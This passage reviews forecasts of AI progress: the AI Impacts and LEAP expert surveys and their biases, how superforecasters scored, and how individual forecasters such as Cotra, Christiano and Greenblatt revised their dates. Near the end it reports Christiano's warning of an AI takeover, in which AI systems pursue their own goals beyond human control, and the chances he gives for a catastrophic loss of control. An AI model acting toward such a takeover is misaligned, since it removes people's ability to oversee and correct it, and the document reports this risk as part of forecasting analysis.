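AI Impacts has tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they take part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Grace shows in the AI Impacts FAQ that few people left after seeing the questions. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The question people skipped most often, at 10%, was about when machines could replace AI researchers.

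Grace also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not answered. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, so their lower response rate could not change the average much. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner. If they were 40% of the researchers invited, they would be about 34% of the respondents, and correcting for the missing six points would make the published date about eight months earlier (0.06 × 11 years).

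People worried about AI risk may be more likely to respond to these surveys. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs, which limits that group's influence on the results. Grace also found that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. This eases the concern about the risk question but does not test whether the same bias affected the forecast dates.

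The 2024 round calls for somewhat more caution. The response rate fell by about a third, and AI Impacts removed 472 of the 2,052 responses (23%) because the invitations had gone to the wrong people. In the FAQ, Grace lists a similar exclusion, apparently of 20% of completed questionnaires, among the weaknesses of the O'Donovan survey. Removing people invited by mistake is sensible, but the mistakes show that the invitation list was unreliable.

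The likely shortage of staff from the leading AI companies is more serious. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks these companies' researchers are probably under-represented because the companies publish less and less at the six venues. This matters because company staff work with models months before anyone else sees them, and their views do seem to differ. If they held the usual range of views, adding a few hundred of them would hardly change an average of 1,580 answers. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Their paper, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would cause explosive growth.

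If company researchers are right, the survey's dates are too late. But these researchers have a financial and professional stake in fast progress, so their confidence is not proof. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expect little from AI are presumably less likely to spend their careers on it. It is unknown which bias is larger, and inviting more authors from the same six venues would not settle it.

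### Two-year-old answers

AI Impacts published the newest answers in the series in September 2026, when they were already nearly two years old. Respondents had given them before OpenAI released GPT-5, before METR published its first time horizons, and long before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A newspaper reader that autumn could easily have mistaken the 2042 forecast for researchers' current view.

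The 2024 forecasts are probably out of date. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys. At that pace, it would have moved another eight or nine years earlier by December 2026, to about 2033. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and opinion could have stalled or jumped since, but two years is a long lag when forecasts change this quickly. Some specific forecasts already look too late. In 2023, respondents thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

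More recent surveys are weaker substitutes. The AAAI survey of March 2025 gave no dates. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll reported by Playtech, the median answer put AGI three to five years away, between late 2029 and late 2031. That is more than ten years before the 2042 date for HLMI, but AGI, meaning an AI that matches a well-trained person at many intellectual tasks, is a much easier target than HLMI, which must beat people at every task, including physical ones.

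The same poll included a question about superintelligence, which is closer to HLMI in difficulty but also covers only intellectual work. Just 5.9% of respondents thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

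## Expert panels and superforecasters, and how their forecasts scored

AI Impacts questions a mostly new group of researchers in each survey and does not score individual respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute has followed forecasters more closely in two projects. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions, and since June 2025 it has sent questions about AI to a single panel nearly every month. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, usually on world politics. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

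Some forecasts from both projects can now be scored. Experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks and in mathematics, and in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters were further off.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines ranging from a couple of years away to 2100. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers instead paid bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

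The groups ended far apart on the long-term questions. The median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, with the widest disagreement over AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In comments on the announcement, several participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the question. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

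The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table below shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four AI questions.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
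| Score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecaster who gives 2.3% to an event that then happens is not necessarily bad, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to explain by luck. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 1 in 500 for the specialists and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, so the four outcomes together were about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts. That exaggerates the difference, because multiplying treats the outcomes as independent, and a single misjudgement about how fast language models were improving would produce all four errors.

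Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The specialists tended to expect more change, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the specialists had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

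Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

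The institute had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100. The superforecasters' poor results on AI are therefore weak evidence against their 1% estimate of the risk of extinction.

The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. Four academics have since argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived, so 1% now looks too low, even if Bostrom does not affirm it by 2030.

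### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first three surveys, or waves, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel then had 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn $2,000 a year for twelve surveys. In these waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. The AI Impacts questionnaire takes about 15 minutes.

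LEAP also pays prizes for accuracy, using what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, one that gives people no reason to misstate their beliefs. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q, the expected penalty is:

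p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the forecaster does best by setting q equal to p. A forecaster who exaggerates for attention or hedges to look sensible earns less on average.

The experts who took part in the first wave differed from the full group the institute invited. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjust for this by giving some answers more weight than others. If ties to effective altruism were the only difference, each affiliated person would count as 0.14 / 0.28 = 0.5 of a respondent and everyone else as 0.86 / 0.72 ≈ 1.19. The method, called raking, repeats this for age, gender, education and other characteristics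 until the respondents' shares roughly match those of the invited experts.

The weights hardly changed the forecasts. The differences between the four kinds of expert were also small, whereas Field and colleagues found larger ones in interviews with academics and company researchers. But weighting cannot correct for differences between the laboratory staff who joined and those who declined, who may know more about unreleased models.

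The panel's main advantage is that its members stay the same, so a change in the average means that some of them revised their answers, not just that different people answered.

Repeated questioning also makes small changes easier to detect. If answers have variance σ² and n people answer each time, the variance of the change in the average is:

- with new people each time: 2σ² / n
- with the same people: 2σ²(1 − r) / n

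Here r is the correlation between a person's two answers. If r is 0.7, the typical error in the measured change is about 55% (√0.3) of what it would be with new people.

The number of experts on the panel who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. If the sceptics leave first, the panel's average forecast moves towards fast progress even if no one changes their mind. The institute can avoid this by comparing only people who answered both times, but the result then describes only those who stayed.

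On many questions each panellist gives a range as well as a middle estimate, so Murphy and colleagues could also split the spread of forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' forecasts

Across all the questions where the variance in forecasts could be split by source, 49% came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among them, so about half would remain even if the experts all agreed.

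### A guess about other people's answers

For the first LEAP report, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. The average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers are therefore forecasts of vote shares, which can differ from how likely each scenario is. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the votes may think that candidate is 90% likely to win.

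Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much it could matter. In an example adapted from titotal's, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, 90% of the panel will say so, and if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. The average share to expect is:

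0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring for this question, which penalises the square of the error. If LEAP penalised the size of the error rather than its square, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. The expert's belief about AI is 23% under both scoring rules.

Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario description, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. Some panellists probably answered the question as written while others gave a plain probability, and nobody can tell who did which.

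The institute corrected the wording. Its report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy, two of the report's authors, defended the question itself to titotal. They said that forecasters may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a prediction of the panel's vote can be scored but a plain probability cannot. Karger added that the error did not affect the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted this, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and suggested asking for the plain probability as well.

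Bouchard also objected to the slow scenario, in which some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. People who expected less progress had no lower option, so their votes would go to "slow" too. The 28% therefore covers everything from almost no progress to progress that would please many roboticists.

### The eighth wave, spring 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel again about AI's importance by 2040, a question from the first wave. The answers use the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*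 gives the average expected level among people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so a change of sample cannot explain the shift in their forecasts. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, closing half the gap between the two groups. In 2025 their most common view was that AI would be a technology of the decade, and by spring 2026 it was that AI would be a technology of the century.

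Some participants became more impressed with AI's prospects and others less, which the averages don't show. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. A survey of new people each year would show only the small net rise.

The eighth wave also asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A stricter test, described in a footnote to the same summary, requires beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

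The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and expects it in 2047 if it happens. The institute's summary gives no AGI date from the public.

The 2050 forecast assumes that agreement comes at some point, which the experts gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave a 50% chance of agreement by 2050, so the overall chance by then is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), halfway between its 50% and 75% points, or around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from different answers, but it is about seven years later than the headline date.

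This question, like the one that titotal criticised, is about a future vote, although the institute described it correctly this time. The panel might take years to agree after AGI arrives, or might agree too early. Even so, the date is surprisingly late. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, before the progress of 2025, and they gave 2042 for HLMI, a harder target that includes physical work. The LEAP panel includes economists and policy specialists, but LEAP has found little difference between kinds of expert, so the wording and format of the questions may account for much of the gap.

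The panel also forecast METR's time horizons, this time at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, the pace METR first measured. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, but the experts allowed about four years for this, or more than three years per doubling. The superforecasters' dates imply a doubling time of about a year and a half. Either both groups expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they considered the two questions separately.

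Before the survey closed, there was already evidence against the slower forecasts. On 8 May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what the panel expected by the end of the year. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days, the recent pace METR measured, an AI would reach 8 hours by about September 2026.

It may be hard to tell when an AI reaches an 80% horizon of 8 hours, because that normally goes with a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR also says that it may publish a model's result some time after the release, or skip the model. A careful forecaster might therefore have chosen a later date, but a few months of delay cannot account for four years.

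In the next two waves, the panel forecast what would follow if AI progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. In the ninth, from May and June, the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 if progress was rapid, and 0.08% if it was slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the chances by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. In the tenth wave, from June and July, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with about 2% a year recently, and gave a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10%, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

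Transformative AI, as Cotra uses the term, would raise economic growth to about 30% a year. Most LEAP experts apparently expect much slower growth in 2050, even after AI can match or beat the best people at nearly everything. The same forecaster can therefore give dates for AGI and transformative AI that are decades apart.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The table adds the panel's medians from the institute's reports.

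| Measure | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 (experts) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
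| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion by end of 2026, for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | About 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In 2025, only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to score 90% or more by the end of 2030. AI reached that score more than four years before then. The experts came closer than the public, whose median forecast for 2030 was 50%, but both groups greatly underestimated AI's progress.

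Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd chose figures halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

A benchmark score can be converted into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a score of 2% is odds of about 0.02 and 40% is odds of 0.67. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to about 40% between late 2024 and the end of 2025, which means the odds doubled about five times. Five more doublings would give odds of about 21, or a score of 96%, at the end of 2026. AI reached 94% in September. A forecaster who extended the trend in percentage points instead of odds would have expected about 78%. Choosing between the two methods was harder in advance than it looks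 now, because a benchmark may contain a few very hard problems that stop progress near the top.

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less solid. This benchmark tests AI on difficult programming problems, and the panel made its forecasts in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, already matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. But a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which the best earlier models had solved one each and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each correct answer therefore adds almost seven points. The panel's 14% amounted to two correct answers and Todd's 53% would be eight, so the forecast was too low by six problems. The benchmark also replaces its problems regularly.

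Revenue is a more practical measure, since customers presumably pay for AI because it is useful to them. Most revenue forecasts were also too low. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion is the exception, and it may turn out to be too high.

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Formal validation for the prize could take several more years, according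 to Todd.

The 2054 date for mathematics also conflicts with the same survey's 2042 date for HLMI, because machines that do every task better than people would also be better at mathematics. The mathematics date was about four years later than in the 2023 survey, even though the HLMI date had moved five years earlier. Researchers seem to have judged mathematical discovery separately from AI in general and to have thought it unusually hard.

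LEAP's experts came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, though a quarter of them gave less than 30%. Todd, who had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, gave 7% by the end of 2027. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% by September 2026, and the AI Impacts median would mean about 4%. Nearly all of these forecasters thought success in 2026 was very unlikely, but almost none thought it was impossible.

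Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Not every group underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews another survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, were also accurate. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. That survey asked about one year ahead, while LEAP's experts forecast up to five years ahead, and a wrong assumption about the rate of progress causes larger errors in longer forecasts.

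An older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that participants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament that paid for accuracy had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in compute, in measures of published research and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

### The economy, and the limits of the scores

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and they have been right. Todd, who underestimated progress on the benchmarks, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

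The size of the economy explains part of this. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion of AI revenue is about 0.3% of that, and some of the revenue comes from other countries. Revenue could triple again and still be hard to see in national statistics. Judging by Todd's 5.7% figure for work tasks, AI seems to help with only a small share of work, and that help usually saves only part of the time a task takes.

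Building AI has affected output more than using it has. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that investment in computing equipment and software made up 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. Furman thought AI accounted for roughly half of economic growth after allowing for what people would otherwise have done with the money. So the forecast of little effect holds for productivity and jobs, but less clearly for spending.

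Todd's October 2026 review may overstate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress, because a forecast that was too low can be proven wrong before its deadline, while one that was too high can't. For example, a forecast of 75% on a benchmark by 2030 is already too low if AI reaches 94% in 2026, but a forecast of 95% by 2030 can't be called too high until 2030, even if AI stalls at 60%. This bias matters least for forecasts that came due at the end of 2025 and most for those about 2030. The misses on FrontierMath and mathematics are so large that the bias is unlikely to explain them.

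The choice of questions also matters. Forecasters answer questions about benchmarks because benchmarks give clear results. AI developers work hardest on skills that they can check automatically, because they can train AI on those skills. There are fewer scores for household robots and long office projects. Naam's comparison of time horizons with AI's work inside OpenAI and Google suggests that AI can do much better on test tasks than on ordinary work. In mathematics, at least, strong benchmark performance did carry over to work outside the test, since AI was solving famous open problems within weeks of reaching 94% on FrontierMath.

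The misses are also partly linked. FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores, time horizons and revenue all rose partly because the same few models improved. Someone who expected slower progress in general would have been wrong about all four, so counting them as four separate failures overstates the evidence against that person's judgement.

Another weakness of Todd's review is that Todd chose which forecasts to include and also made some of them. Todd reports doing better than most, which a reader should discount a little. The main conclusion, that almost everyone underestimated AI, also supports Todd's March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the review lists Todd's worst errors, including the 7%, and anyone can check the panel's medians against the institute's own reports. Todd's forecasts of $225 billion in revenue and a six-hour horizon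 are for the end of December 2026.

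## Individual forecasters and the Metaculus community

The LEAP panel surveys the same people each time, but its reports mostly give averages. Tracking how one person's view has changed requires at least two dated forecasts published by that person. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 such series of forecasts, from 13 people, FutureSearch itself and Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who signs up.

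Most forecasters in these records moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, did not. Many then moved their dates later during 2025, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd chose an earlier date that year. Everyone in the records who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

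Forecasts moved later in 2025, before the models of early 2026 came out. Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, said in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that one reason was that people had begun to notice how uneven AI's abilities were and how slowly the real world changes.

### One chart, many definitions

FutureSearch defines AGI for the whole chart as the point when "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". Few of the forecasters used those words, and FutureSearch admits that the match is a stretch for some of them. The chart treats an AI that codes better than any engineer as roughly the same event as an AI that can do 99% of remote jobs. The Metaculus question also requires a robot, although FutureSearch's definition covers only cognitive labor.

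This matters most when one person switches milestones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has median dates for two milestones that are about three and a half years apart. If he had published the earlier date in 2025 and the later one in 2026, the chart would have shown a delay of three and a half years even though he hadn't changed his mind. FutureSearch also rounded the forecast dates to four points in time and estimated some of the uncertainty ranges. The chart is therefore good evidence of which way forecasts moved, especially when nearly all of them moved the same way, but poor evidence of how far.

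It also leaves out people who rarely give precise dates, which excludes many of the best-known names in AI.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That week he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". His main reason was that GPT-4's learning method might be better than the brain's, since it knew far more than any person while having far fewer connections than a brain. Digital copies of a model can also share what each has learned, which people cannot do.

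Yoshua Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even a century away. He too shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years that summer, after ChatGPT mastered language much sooner than he had expected.

Both ranges start in 2028, so nobody can score them yet, but the deadline for an older forecast of Hinton's has passed. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That figure measures whether AI replaced radiologists rather than whether it outperformed them, so it tests Hinton's advice more than his forecast.

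### Cotra and Christiano in 2026

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was 2050. By 2022, it was 2040. By early 2026, according to Redwood Research, she expected "AI research parity" around the start of 2030. At parity, a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. This is a lower bar than transformative AI, so only part of the ten-year difference between her 2022 and 2026 forecasts reflects a change in her views.

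On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. Extending the old trend would have given a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case progress was speeding up. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Seven weeks after making the forecast, she withdrew it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

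The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. She put more weight on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take people over eight hours. She also suspected that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones. If so, AIs that can reliably do two weeks' work could divide a project of any size among themselves. She thought this would probably not work completely, because people on a long project need a sense of the whole.

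METR's November report on Anthropic moved Cotra much further, and she called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She reasoned that capability grows through compute and better methods, so if compute keeps its old pace and overall progress doubles, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. With Epoch AI's growth rates for 2020 to 2025, the figure is about three times. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, so after several months perhaps ten times the labour is needed.

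If that gain keeps growing as models improve, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this calculation naive, and it is not a median forecast. Each step also depends on METR's twofold figure, for which Anthropic withheld most of the evidence. OpenAI published its own research on the question later in November, and a November 2026 Mother Jones article reports that the company found only a small increase in its pace on a similar measure. That finding is more believable because OpenAI would presumably benefit from appearing to accelerate.

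Paul Christiano helped invent the method that trained ChatGPT on human feedback, and he has sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation since September 2026. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Preventing an AI takeover*, that he put the chances at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He had given the same figures a year earlier for a "singularity", a period of runaway technological progress. The 2030 figure works out to roughly 2% or 3% a year. In November 2026, Patel reported Christiano's new estimate in *We could be 12 months away from AIs*. If nobody slows down, Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

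He explained the change in the Hinton Lectures, three public lectures in Toronto. In the first, Christiano warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and even a president could not stop them. He put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, since he did not expect them to go that fast, and said that none of these numbers came from a quantitative model.

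His main evidence was the speed of recent progress. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, in which the share AI completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also thought that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the whole previous decade had. He then asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He said that machine learning is messier and its experiments need more computing power, but that companies are also putting far more effort into automating it.

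His estimates changed less that autumn than his tone did. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By November he had raised the chance that progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two thirds, based on data he called low-confidence. That doubled the odds, as a consistent forecaster should do after seeing evidence twice as likely with acceleration as without it. Most of the change in his views between 2023 and 2026 must therefore have happened before September.

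Cotra and Christiano are married, as Mother Jones notes, and both had the same METR report in mind, so the changes in their forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The magazine also describes the fear of a government overthrow by May as an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks.

### Greenblatt's moves in both directions

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecast dates somewhat later because much larger training runs had not produced the jump in ability he had thought possible. By the following spring, he had raised the chance he gave to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

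Redwood Research published his account of what he had got wrong. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. The actual figure looked more like 20 times, and more than 100 times was plausible. He had overlooked that easy checking helps in two ways. Companies can train models on such tasks, and a finished model can test its own work, notice mistakes and keep going. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster.

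He cautioned that AI still showed poor judgement when he tried to automate his own safety research, and that its judgement was improving more slowly than its coding. His median forecast for AI research parity was early 2031, a year later than Cotra's. He said his estimates were unstable and that he had moved them slightly later again in the week before publishing. METR's autumn report on Anthropic suggested that he had again underestimated AI's effect on research.

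Greenblatt also points out that the gap between the medians for two milestones can differ from the time he expects between them. His medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at everything are three and a half years apart, but he expects the second to follow the first in about 1.75 years. For example, if each of two consecutive, independent steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, the median for each step is one year. Both steps take one year only 36% of the time, so the median for finishing both is 11 years. The medians for finishing the first step and finishing both are therefore ten years apart, although the second step will most likely take one year.

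### Shane Legg's unchanged date

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged. The forecast was a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. In October 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He repeated the figure in December 2025, and in September 2026 he remained "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported.

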